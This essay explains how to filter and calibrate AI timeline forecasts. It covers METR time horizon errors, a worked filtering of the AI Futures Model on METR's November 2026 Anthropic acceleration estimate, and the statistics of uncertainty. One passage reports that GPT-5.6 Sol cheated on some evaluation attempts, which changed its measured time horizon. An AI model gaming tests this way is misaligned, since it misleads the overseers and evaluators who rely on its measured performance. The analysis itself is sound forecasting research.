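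Researchers often repeat the process in waves. They reject the implausible part of the parameter space, then run and test new members in what remains. This helps when an observation is so unusual that only a few of the original members survive. *A Semi-Automatic Method for History Matching using Sequential Monte Carlo* (2017) notes that researchers commonly spread the new points evenly through that space instead of choosing them at random. This works well for finding the boundary of the surviving region. But if the forecaster wants percentiles from the final set, the members have to follow the original priors within that region or be weighted to match them. Otherwise, a doubling time that the forecaster thought unlikely could end up with as many members as one that seemed very likely.

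### How filtering differs from calibration

All four methods keep or discard finished runs without changing them, whereas calibration adjusts each member to fit the data before it runs. The two are easy to confuse because petroleum engineers use "history matching" for a kind of calibration. Di Federico and Durlofsky (2025), in *3D latent diffusion models for parameterizing and history matching facies systems*, started with many possible maps of the rock around a set of wells. They adjusted the maps, rather than discarding any, until the simulated flows matched the observations.

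Setting the effective compute required for AC from time horizon data, as the original AI Futures Model did, is also calibration.

Calibrating the uplift example shows the difference. Instead of drawing the doubling time, the forecaster draws present uplift, fixes uplift 12 months ago at 1.2, and solves for D:

D = 12 / log₂((u − 1)/0.2)

Present uplifts of 1.5, 2 and 3 give doubling times of 9.1, 5.2 and 3.6 months. Combining these with three values of U gives nine members, all of which match the past exactly. Their forecasts for AC range from 7.8 to 57.1 months away, with a median of 22.0. The nine members kept after rejection gave almost the same result, but the forecaster had to run 27 members to find them.

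Calibration is therefore more efficient, and its advantage grows quickly with the number of observations. In this form it has two drawbacks. It treats the figure of 1.2 as exact, though the forecaster can fix this by drawing the past value from a range too. It also overrides the prior for the doubling time. If the forecaster had thought a doubling time of nine months very unlikely, few members of the original sample would have it, so few would remain after filtering. In the calibrated ensemble, the number of such members depends instead on the forecaster's beliefs about present uplift.

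A forecaster can't test an ensemble on the data used to calibrate it. If calibration makes every member match the latest time horizon, filtering on that time horizon removes nothing, and the match doesn't show whether the model is accurate. The forecaster has to filter on something else, such as coding uplift or an earlier time horizon that wasn't used in calibration.

### Errors in the time horizon data

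METR's time horizons are the obvious data for filtering AI forecasts, because they cover several years and many forecasting models output a time horizon. However, the estimates are uncertain. METR (2026) introduced a new version of its task set, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. The upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was still 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the old version. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimated times for the rest.

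If that upper bound is the top of a 95% interval, and errors are symmetrical when measured in doublings, the standard deviation is about 0.6 doublings. History matching that assumes no model error then keeps every member within a factor of 3.6 of the measurement. For a measured time horizon of 10 hours, it would keep members from 2.8 to 36 hours. If time horizons double every four months, the lowest of these is more than a year behind the highest.

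Analysis choices add to this. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Fixing it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, but it also lowers the growth rate. Suppose the best time horizon had risen eightfold in a year, a doubling time of four months. If the correction lowers the later figure by 20% and leaves the earlier one alone, the rise is 6.4-fold and the doubling time is 4.5 months. A forecaster who had kept only members whose growth rate closely matched the original data would have kept the wrong ones.

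The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied far more. METR put its 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the system cheated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. With the same standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, filtering on 11.3 hours would keep members that predicted between about 3 and 40 hours, while filtering on 270 hours would keep only those that predicted more than 75, so no member could pass both filters.

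If a single observation variance were wide enough to cover all three figures, the filter would reject almost nothing. Running the filter once for each way of counting and publishing the results side by side is more informative. Before doing that, a forecaster should ask which count matches the quantity in the model. If time horizon stands for the work an AI can do for a company, an attempt that passes by cheating shouldn't count as a success. Such problems are unlikely to go away soon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

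### Old versions and shared errors

Past measurements may not be on the same scale as new ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the time horizons of seven AI systems under the old and new versions of METR's measurements. One doubling between systems on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. At that ratio, a time horizon that doubles every five months on the old version would double about every four on the new. If a forecaster fits members to the old data and then checks them against the new, good members will appear to predict progress that is too slow.

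Counting measurements can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the same audit, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time horizon programme. These results share tasks, scoring rules and statistical methods, so an error in any of these affects many results. Suppose a member misses ten measurements by one standard deviation each, all in the same direction. If the errors are independent, its likelihood weight is exp(−5), or 0.007. If all ten measurements share a single error, they amount to one observation and the weight is 0.61. Treating the shared error as ten independent errors would give the member about one-ninetieth of the weight it should have.

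Models that use effective compute are also hard to check against past data. Costa found only seven systems with both a published estimate of training compute and a 50% time horizon from METR. Developers rarely disclose compute for their recent closed systems, so a filter based on the relation between compute and time horizon would rely on a few data points, mostly from older systems.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

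Forecasters can also check members against a different target, and that choice can determine which members they keep. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% time horizon on these tasks was therefore still below about three hours in October, compared with at least 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks.

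In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

OpenAI's figures support him on the level of capability, but the evidence on growth is mixed. A logistic curve through the two success rates for each month, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, puts the 50% time horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It therefore doubled about every five months, close to the trend on METR's tasks. On the same curves, the 80% time horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. Both calculations extrapolate below the range of the data, the second by a long way, so neither is precise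 enough to filter on. But they show that the forecaster's choice of success rate could determine whether a filter keeps members that predict fast growth or slow growth.

The observation has to measure the same quantity that the model outputs. If a forecaster set the time horizon required for AC with METR's tasks in mind, filtering on OpenAI's internal figures would discard members for failing to match a quantity they don't predict. Anyone persuaded by Naam should restate the requirement in terms of real work before filtering on data about real work.

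## A worked case: how the AI Futures Model was filtered in November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much Anthropic's AI progress had sped up and how much of the speedup came from AI. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published the results of filtering the AI Futures Model on that estimate. The surviving trajectories had a median SAR date of February 2027, three months away. The authors wrote quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

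### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, about 11 weeks. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased systems, figures on training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It held back a few items that it considered too sensitive, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successors.)

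The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's systems have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7x in the technical documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's 1.9x is higher because it includes newer systems that Anthropic hadn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three of these systems, which finished training between July and October.

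METR's overall judgement was looser. Most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its systems about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. Members of the team also disagreed with each other. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define.

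METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October, and thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the best internal system estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and a twelvefold gain for individuals doesn't speed up the whole company twelvefold.

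### From 1.9x to 1.7x

METR's 1.9x includes every cause of faster progress, so a forecaster has to separate out AI's part before comparing it with the AI-attributable acceleration in the model. The historical pace is 1, so the increase is 0.9. If 80% of that comes from AI, then

AI-attributable acceleration = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

This agrees with the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues used. Starting from METR's rounder figure of 2x would give 1.8x. Splitting the speed-up as a product instead of a sum would give 1.9^0.8, or 1.67x. The choice of arithmetic therefore matters little, but the two inputs matter a lot:

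| Total speed-up | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x | 1.3x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x | 1.9x |
| 3x | 2x | 2.6x | 3x |

A forecaster who takes METR's uncertainty seriously has to consider most of this table. The 1.3x and 3x values have no stated probability, so treating them as the ends of a 95% interval would be a guess.

It also matters what the 1.72x is compared with. If other causes supply the remaining 0.18, Anthropic without AI would now be progressing at 1.18 times its historical pace. AI then makes today's progress 1.61 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9/1.18). A model that calculates AI's effect by switching AI off in the present should match 1.61x, while one that compares with the past should match 1.72x. (The 1.7x published with Haiku 5.5 is a different quantity. It is a total speed-up that leaves out the newest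 systems, and its agreement with the filter value is a coincidence.)

Speeding up overall progress 1.7x also takes much more than a 1.7x gain in employees' productivity. Suppose growth in training compute and improvements in software each supplied half of past progress, and AI speeds up only the software half. Software then has to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. If software progress rises with the square root of research labour, because experiments also need chips, AI has to make researchers about 5.8 times as productive.

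These proportions are invented, but they help in interpreting estimates of productivity. In a July note, Kwa (2026) considered Anthropic's report that its contributors had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was equally good and no wordier, he concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagreed. With the invented proportions, doubling productivity would raise the overall pace to only about 1.2x.

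### Selecting the trajectories

The AI Futures Project had published its previous forecasts less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive of the model's distributions, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, assigned a probability of less than 4% to an acceleration of at least 1.7x in November 2026.

The authors didn't change the equations or the parameter distributions, so the filter shows what the August model implies if the surprising observation is right, but it doesn't correct whatever made that observation surprising.

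Of 10,000 draws from Kokotajlo's distribution, fewer than 400 would reach 1.7x by November, and some of those would go far beyond it. If a further condition kept one in five of those 400, fewer than 80 would remain, too few to estimate the 10th percentile reliably. Anyone repeating the exercise should start with at least 100,000 draws and report how many survive each condition.

In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The February 2027 median is nearly two years earlier, although his August figure was an adjusted forecast and the new one is unadjusted model output.

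The survivors can have atypical parameter values even though the prior distributions were kept. In the median survivor, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The filter used only the acceleration, but in these equations an acceleration of 1.7x usually comes with good research taste. SAR requires AI to match the best researchers, so AI with good taste in September is already close to SAR.

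### Adding a condition for May

Lifland and colleagues also ran a version that required an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026 as well as 1.7x in November. Adding the May condition made the forecast slower, which may seem odd, since 1.2x in May is further evidence that AI was already speeding up research.

The reason is that the two values together determine a growth rate. Suppose that (acceleration − 1) doubles at a steady rate, which is simpler than what happens in the full model. These members all reach 1.7x in November and differ in where they stood in May:

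| Acceleration in May 2026 | Doubling time of (acceleration − 1) | Months from November 2026 until 5x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 2.1 months | 5 |
| 1.2x | 3.3 months | 8 |
| 1.3x | 4.9 months | 12 |
| 1.4x | 7.4 months | 19 |

A filter on November alone keeps all four members. Adding the May condition removes the fastest member and the two slowest, so the median could in principle move either way. In the AI Futures Model it moved later, because most of the trajectories that reached 1.7x by November had been growing faster than the two values imply. This is expected when the observation falls in the top 4% of the prior, because few members begin with a high acceleration and many of those that reach 1.7x get there through a steep recent rise.

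The version with both conditions uses more of the evidence and is the better guide if the May value is reliable. But the table shows that the doubling time depends heavily on that value. Instead of 3.3 months, it is 2.1 months if the true figure was 1.1x and 4.9 months if it was 1.3x, a difference that staff surveys could hardly detect.

The November value is similarly uncertain. With AI's share at 80%, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x becomes 1.24x to 2.6x. At a doubling time of 3.3 months, moving from the bottom of that range to the top takes about nine months. A filter that accepted only values very close to 1.7x would leave out that uncertainty and make the ensemble's spread too narrow.

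### Simpler extrapolations and the authors' forecasts

The authors compared the filtered model with five simpler methods:

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model, 1.7x in November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Software research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's R&D at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
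| Tom Davidson's toy model | During 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The line for research taste is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so comparing the two is most useful. The filtered model gives dates five to seven months earlier because it usually starts from a higher level of taste in September 2026 and because it lets automation speed up progress further, while the straight line holds the recent rate constant. A reader who doubts that AI has the taste of a median researcher therefore has reason to put more weight on the later dates.

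Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently brought a larger increase in AI's uplift to software research, and the method in the third row extends that trend in a straight line. The resulting date is December 2027 if staff reports of past uplift are accurate, and July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help 12 months ago. The second date is earlier because a lower starting point makes the rise steeper, as in the May example.

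Two of the other results need qualifications. Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements can speed up further improvements without more hardware, and it doesn't give the probability of that. The labour extrapolation relies on staff estimates, which may be too high, although the authors also thought an exponential curve might be too conservative.

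All six methods put SAR between February 2027 and the middle of 2028, but they share data and two of them share equations. thezvi also cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal automation data, which projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly reach near-full automation by the end of that year. Todd's result supports the authors' calculation but adds no new observations.

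In their final forecasts, all the authors expected SAR to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the largest single influence on these forecasts. None of the authors simply adopted the filtered median, and their 2027 window is wide enough that the simple extrapolations could still be right.

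### Checking the survivors' research taste

The filter selected members by their acceleration, so the research taste they predict can be tested against other evidence. METR's account of how people at Anthropic work provides a rough test.

METR heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than through fully autonomous contributions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's view by saying that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". His full statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

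McCandlish's point is consistent with the median survivor, because the median researcher doesn't make the most important contributions either. A few exceptional people probably make most of those. The finding about assistance is harder to reconcile with the median survivor. If AI could choose and interpret experiments as well as Anthropic's median researcher, and could also write most of the code, we would expect it to run many ordinary projects from start to finish. METR was told that this is not yet the main way AI helps.

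The two would be compatible if AI has good taste but is too unreliable to work unsupervised for weeks, or if managers do not yet trust it with expensive chips. Either explanation would make SAR less imminent, because SAR requires reliability as well as taste. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, but its evidence still fits a world in which AI substantially speeds up human researchers better than one in which it is three months from replacing them.

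A forecaster could make this test part of the filter by adding a condition on research taste or on the share of projects that AI completes alone. Either condition would need a measurement, and there is no public one for research taste. The closest measurement of completed projects is OpenAI's success rates on its internal research tasks, but these come from another company and measure whether an agent finishes a task someone has already defined. They don't measure how well it chooses which tasks are worth doing, which is a large part of research taste.

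### Why the model missed

Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations in both the parameter values and the equations. They described the analysis as highly preliminary and couldn't reach strong conclusions. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by AI systems that are close to AC.

That possibility would change what the filter has found. In the AI Futures Model, faster coding runs into a shortage of chips for experiments, so a large acceleration usually also needs better research taste. But coding by nearly autonomous AI might help more than the equations allow, for example if engineers can find bugs before a large run or reduce the compute each experiment needs. AI could then raise the overall pace to 1.7x while its taste remained well below a median researcher's. METR's observation would still be correct, but SAR would be further away than in the survivors.

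The filtered ensemble still uses the old equations, so every surviving member reaches 1.7x in a way they allow. If the real cause of the 1.7x is missing from the model, the filter selects members in which another parameter compensates for it. Here that parameter may be research taste, which also controls the wait for SAR. Running the same filter on a second model, in which coding contributes more, would show how much the February date depends on this compensation.

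If instead the equations are sound and the authors set the parameters for the present level of research taste or its growth too low, the filter has worked as intended and the early dates follow. The acceleration figure alone isn't enough to tell whether the parameters or the equations are at fault. The finding that AI mainly assists people is some evidence for the explanation based on coding.

METR's result surprised other people too. thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. The team reasoned that research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growing compute, so a large acceleration would need remarkable growth in other inputs. thezvi changed his own expectations only slightly, and thought that people who changed theirs a lot had misjudged the earlier evidence.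 Six weeks earlier, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5x.

It is also possible that the model was closer to right than the comparison suggests, because METR may have overestimated the acceleration. It lists three ways this could have happened:

- causes other than AI may explain more of Anthropic's progress
- the index concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check
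- Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look exceptional

On the third, if Anthropic's normal pace was 20% higher than the historical period suggests, the speed-up falls from 1.9x to 1.58x. With AI's share still at 80%, the AI-attributable part falls from 1.72x to 1.47x. That is probably still higher than the August model predicted, but filtering on it would keep a less extreme set of members.

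METR could equally have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

### One company and redacted evidence

The filter uses data from one company, Anthropic. This matters less for the SAR date than for applying 1.7x to the whole industry, because the first developer to build SAR sets the date. If Anthropic is close, slower progress elsewhere doesn't delay it. A company that was behind can also improve quickly for a while by catching up, and METR's concern that the earlier period was unusually slow leaves open the possibility that this happened at Anthropic.

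A related objection is that one large jump can look like faster growth. thezvi acknowledges that someone looking only at released systems could see a step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. He argues that unreleased systems rule this out because they continue the faster trend, but outsiders can't test those systems. If there was only one jump, progress would return to its old rate from a higher level, and extrapolating the past year's slope would give a SAR date that is too early.

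METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal because Anthropic redacted so much. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might not have reached 80%.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97x. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level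 of acceleration that was occurring".

If these August figures measure the same thing as the filter, AI had already passed 1.7x by August, so a path from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November is too low in August. They may instead measure the speed of research work, which can rise faster than the overall pace of progress. A forecaster needs to determine which they measure before using them as a third condition.

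McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but it doesn't make the number more certain. METR's independence helps somewhat. Donations fund it, and it doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their systems. It also published criticism of Anthropic on the same day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the systems of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those systems had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

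Naam's objection to extrapolating METR's time horizons applies here too. It is hard to believe that AI that still fails more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks is a few months from replacing every researcher. OpenAI's success rates show how much autonomous research still has to improve, but they come from a different company and have been rising quickly, so they are not evidence that progress is slow.

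This objection is stronger against the February date than against the 1.7x. Engineers can work much faster with an assistant that fails half the time, provided they notice the failures and the assistant is cheap to run again. A company that dismissed its researchers would have nobody to notice the failures. A forecaster can therefore consistently accept METR's estimate of the acceleration, reject February 2027 as a median, and still expect SAR sooner than in the August forecasts.

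METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the supporting analysis, which thezvi regrets. The conclusion supports the filtered model less than it seems to, because the forecasts that passed the filter depend on continued acceleration, and the absence of visible obstacles shows only that such acceleration is possible.

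In his statement of 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety policy. A monthly series of AI's contribution, calculated the same way throughout, and a separate figure for research that AI completes without help would be most useful for rerunning the filter. The series would replace the present filter's two dates with a measured growth rate, and the separate figure would test whether the survivors' high research taste is real.

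## Reading the spread after filtering

Filtering an ensemble doesn't always narrow its range of forecasts, though forecasters tend to expect it to. In the 27-member example, a check on past uplift removed two thirds of the members and left the range of AC dates exactly as wide as before. When the range does narrow, greater confidence is justified only if the rejected members conflicted with new evidence and their forecasts differed from those of the members that passed.

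### Why data can widen a range

Let X be the wait until AC and Y an observation that the forecaster is about to make. The law of total variance is

Var(X) = E[Var(X | Y)] + Var(E[X | Y])

The left side is the variance before the observation. The first term on the right is the variance that remains afterwards, averaged over everything the forecaster might see. The second term measures how much the mean forecast would vary across possible observations. It can't be negative, so the variance can't increase on average, although a particular observation can increase it.

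Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to a model of steady progress, in which the wait for AC has a mean of 3 years and a standard deviation of 1. The other 10% goes to a model with long stalls, with a mean of 8 years and a standard deviation of 5. The combined standard deviation is 2.4 years. Time horizons might hardly grow over the next year, which has a 5% chance under the first model and a 60% chance under the second. Counting all waits from the same starting date, the two possible outcomes are:

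| Next year | Chance | Weight on the stall model afterwards | Mean wait | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons keep growing | 89.5% | 4% | 3.2 years | 1.8 years |
| Time horizons hardly grow | 10.5% | 57% | 5.9 years | 4.6 years |

The average remaining variance is 5.0, down from 5.65, as the law of total variance implies. But a forecaster who sees the bad year ends up with nearly twice the original standard deviation without having made a mistake.

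Variance is awkward for AC dates because it is infinite if some runs never reach AC. A yes-or-no question avoids this, since an event with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). After METR's November report, thezvi put the chance of SAR in 2027 a little under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Someone whom the report moved from 10% to 45% on that question would think SAR was closer but be less certain whether it would arrive in 2027, and the variance would rise from 0.09 to about 0.25, almost the maximum.

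### Parameters that the data cannot constrain

Suppose surveys establish that coding uplift is 2x and that (uplift − 1) doubles every 5 months. The wait for AC still depends on U, the uplift at AC. If U has an 80% range of 10x to 40x, the 80% range for the wait is nearly 11 months wide, and more data on past uplift won't narrow it. A builder who fixed U at 20x to keep the model simple would report a wait of 21 months with no range.

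The forecaster can find such parameters by comparing each parameter's spread before and after filtering. If the spread of U hasn't changed, U's contribution to the forecast comes entirely from the prior. This comparison misses constants, so the forecaster should first give every constant a range. The forecaster can then publish the forecast at a low and a high value of U, and look for evidence about U itself.

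That evidence may differ in kind from the data already in use. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's August update objected that a speed-up of human coders, however large, doesn't show that AI can work without them. On this view, a company could see 30x uplift and still need its engineers. If so, records of projects that AI finished alone would be a better guide to U than any survey of uplift.

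### The same data used twice

If a prior and a new measurement are equally precise and their errors are independent, combining them halves the variance. Counting the same measurement again adds no information but cuts the variance to a third of the original, which makes the standard deviation 18% smaller than it should be.

This is easy to spot when a model matches the data by construction. The AI Futures Project converts effective compute into a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index so that every run matches the current score (161 in August) and the current growth rate (15 points a year). Checking the August runs against those two numbers would therefore test only the conversion, and would remove none of the runs, however strict the tolerance.

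Data that influenced a forecaster's judgement are harder to trace. In August, Lifland raised his median estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3, because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. The same work influenced Halstead's estimate of 2.69, while Kokotajlo left his at 3. The evaluation could therefore serve as a fresh test of runs drawn from Kokotajlo's parameters, but Lifland and Halstead had already used some of its information in their estimates. A builder can record which priors each dataset influenced and which equations it calibrated, and reserve some data for the filter.

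### A tolerance that ignores error

The 1.7x in the November filter has a wide margin of error. The Indian Express quotes METR's 95% interval for the total acceleration as 1.5x to 2.8x, so with AI's share at 80%, AI's contribution is between 1.4x and 2.44x. The part above 1 ranges from 0.4 to 1.44, a span of 1.85 doublings, so its standard deviation is about 0.47 doublings.

AI's share is uncertain too. If its 80% range is 50% to 100% (an invented range), it adds a standard deviation of about 0.39 doublings. Independent errors combine as squares:

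√(0.47² + 0.39²) ≈ 0.61 doublings

At 3.3 months per doubling, the rate implied by 1.2x in May and 1.7x in November, this is about two months. The date on which AI-attributable acceleration reaches any given level therefore has an 80% range of about five months, before allowing for error in the doubling time or the equations. A filtered range narrower than that would suggest that the tolerance was too tight. Setting the tolerance from the combined errors, including a guess at the model's own error, would fix this.

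The choice of data matters less here. Thezvi notes that the total acceleration is about 1.7x without Anthropic's unreleased systems. Excluding them also lowers AI's contribution from 1.72x to 1.56x. The exclusion moves the date by little more than a month.

### Survivors from the tail of the prior

When an observation is very surprising, the few members that match it come from a part of the prior that the forecaster probably never thought about. Suppose two forecasters agree that (uplift − 1) doubles in 5 months at the median, 2.5 at the 10th percentile and 10 at the 90th. One uses a lognormal distribution and the other a log-uniform one. Reaching AC takes 4.25 doublings. Then an observation removes everything except the fastest 4% of members:

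| Prior | Wait before filtering (10th, 50th, 90th) | Wait after filtering (10th, 50th, 90th) |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 10.6, 21.2, 42.5 months | 5.1, 7.0, 8.0 months |
| Log-uniform | 10.6, 21.2, 42.5 months | 9.0, 9.2, 9.5 months |

Both filtered ranges are narrow, and they don't overlap. The difference comes entirely from the shape of the distribution below the 10th percentile, and neither forecaster chose that shape with two-month doubling times in mind. Running more simulations would make both answers more precise but wouldn't remove the difference.

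The warning sign is that the forecasts that pass the filter have parameter values clustered outside the range where most of the prior lies. A forecaster who sees this should redraw the sample from a distribution with the same percentiles and a different tail, and check whether the result holds. The people who set the priors should also read a few of the remaining forecasts in full and decide whether they believe them.

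Outside evidence can help with that decision. In the November filter, the median survivor already had the research taste of a median researcher. When Halstead explained his August forecast, he cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. This makes the survivors more plausible, but it isn't decisive, because much of research taste is choosing between directions when nobody can verify the choice for months.

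### How far to trust the model itself

A filter compares the members of one model with each other. A surprising observation is also evidence about whether the model itself is right, but filtering doesn't use it that way.

Take some invented numbers. A forecaster gives a model 90% trust and gives the other 10% to unspecified alternatives. The model assigned a probability of 4% to what then happened, and the alternatives assigned 30%. By Bayes' rule, the new trust in the model is

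(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.30) = 0.036 / 0.066 ≈ 55%

Suppose the filtered model gives SAR an 80% chance of arriving in 2027, while the alternatives give it 40%. The forecaster's probability should be about 62%, but someone who only filters inside the model and ignores the alternatives will report 80%.

The weak point is the 30%, since alternatives that nobody has specified don't predict anything. The result depends heavily on it, and on the starting trust:

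| Trust before | Alternatives assigned 10% | Alternatives assigned 30% | Alternatives assigned 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 55% | 38% |
| 70% | 48% | 24% | 13% |

For the November case, 30% may be too high. The result also surprised METR's own team and Greenblatt, so relying on other people's views in August might not have helped. If the alternatives did little better than the model, the surprise is a weak reason to abandon the model.

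Trust in the model falls even less after allowing for measurement error, because the high figure METR reported in November could be wrong. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 70% of the time when AI-attributable acceleration really is at least 1.7x, and 10% of the time when it isn't. The model then gives the report a probability of about 12% and the alternatives give it 28%, so trust in the model falls only from 90% to 80%.

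With the same numbers, the model's probability that acceleration had really reached 1.7x would be only 23%, because its prior probability for 1.7x was so low that a false alarm is more likely. If the false-alarm rate is 2% instead of 10%, the probability is 59%. In either case, a forecaster who believed the August model should have left considerable weight on slower ensemble members, but a filter that keeps only members near 1.7x gives them none.

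Specifying alternative models is better than guessing what they would have predicted. In an older review of AI timelines, Epoch AI compared five explicit models of when transformative or general AI would arrive. Their medians ranged from 2052, for Cotra's biological anchors, to after 3000, for a model that extrapolates the rate at which researchers make important discoveries. Three of the five had medians after 2100. Filtering within a single model could not have revealed a disagreement that large.

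Epoch AI's staff then weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate. On average they gave Cotra's model half the weight, but individual weights differed. Three staff members' weights, applied separately, give a 26%, 38% or 41% chance of such AI by 2050. Epoch AI found that how the models were combined mattered even more than the weights. For example, if one model gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, averaging the probabilities gives about 26%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. A forecaster has to choose between these rules before seeing their results.

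### Why agreement counts for less than it seems

Forecasters often become more confident when several methods give similar dates. If n estimates each have variance s², and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Averaging three independent estimates cuts the variance to a third of a single estimate's. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the average keeps 87% of the variance and 93% of the standard deviation. Adding more methods with the same correlation cannot bring the variance below 80%.

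The AI Futures Project had three estimates for AC, based on time horizon, coding uplift and company revenue, and in August they gave similar dates. The authors called this "a somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness and added that they were still very uncertain. That caution is justified, because there are several reasons to expect a high correlation:

- The three methods share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about compute and automated research.
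- For each method, the same person guesses important inputs. With time horizon and revenue, these include the value that corresponds to AC. With coding uplift, they are the present uplift and its doubling time.
- The time horizon and revenue methods both use benchmark scores. As Naam argues, benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks whose results a program can judge.
- The authors admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards parameters that confirmed their existing views.

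Kokotajlo gave the agreement more weight. He had guessed the parameters without working out which dates they implied, and was struck that all three methods gave basically the same answer. He also used a fourth method, comparing real events with the *AI 2027* scenario. He judged that progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would put AC in mid-2027. A pace of 60% would put it in early 2028.

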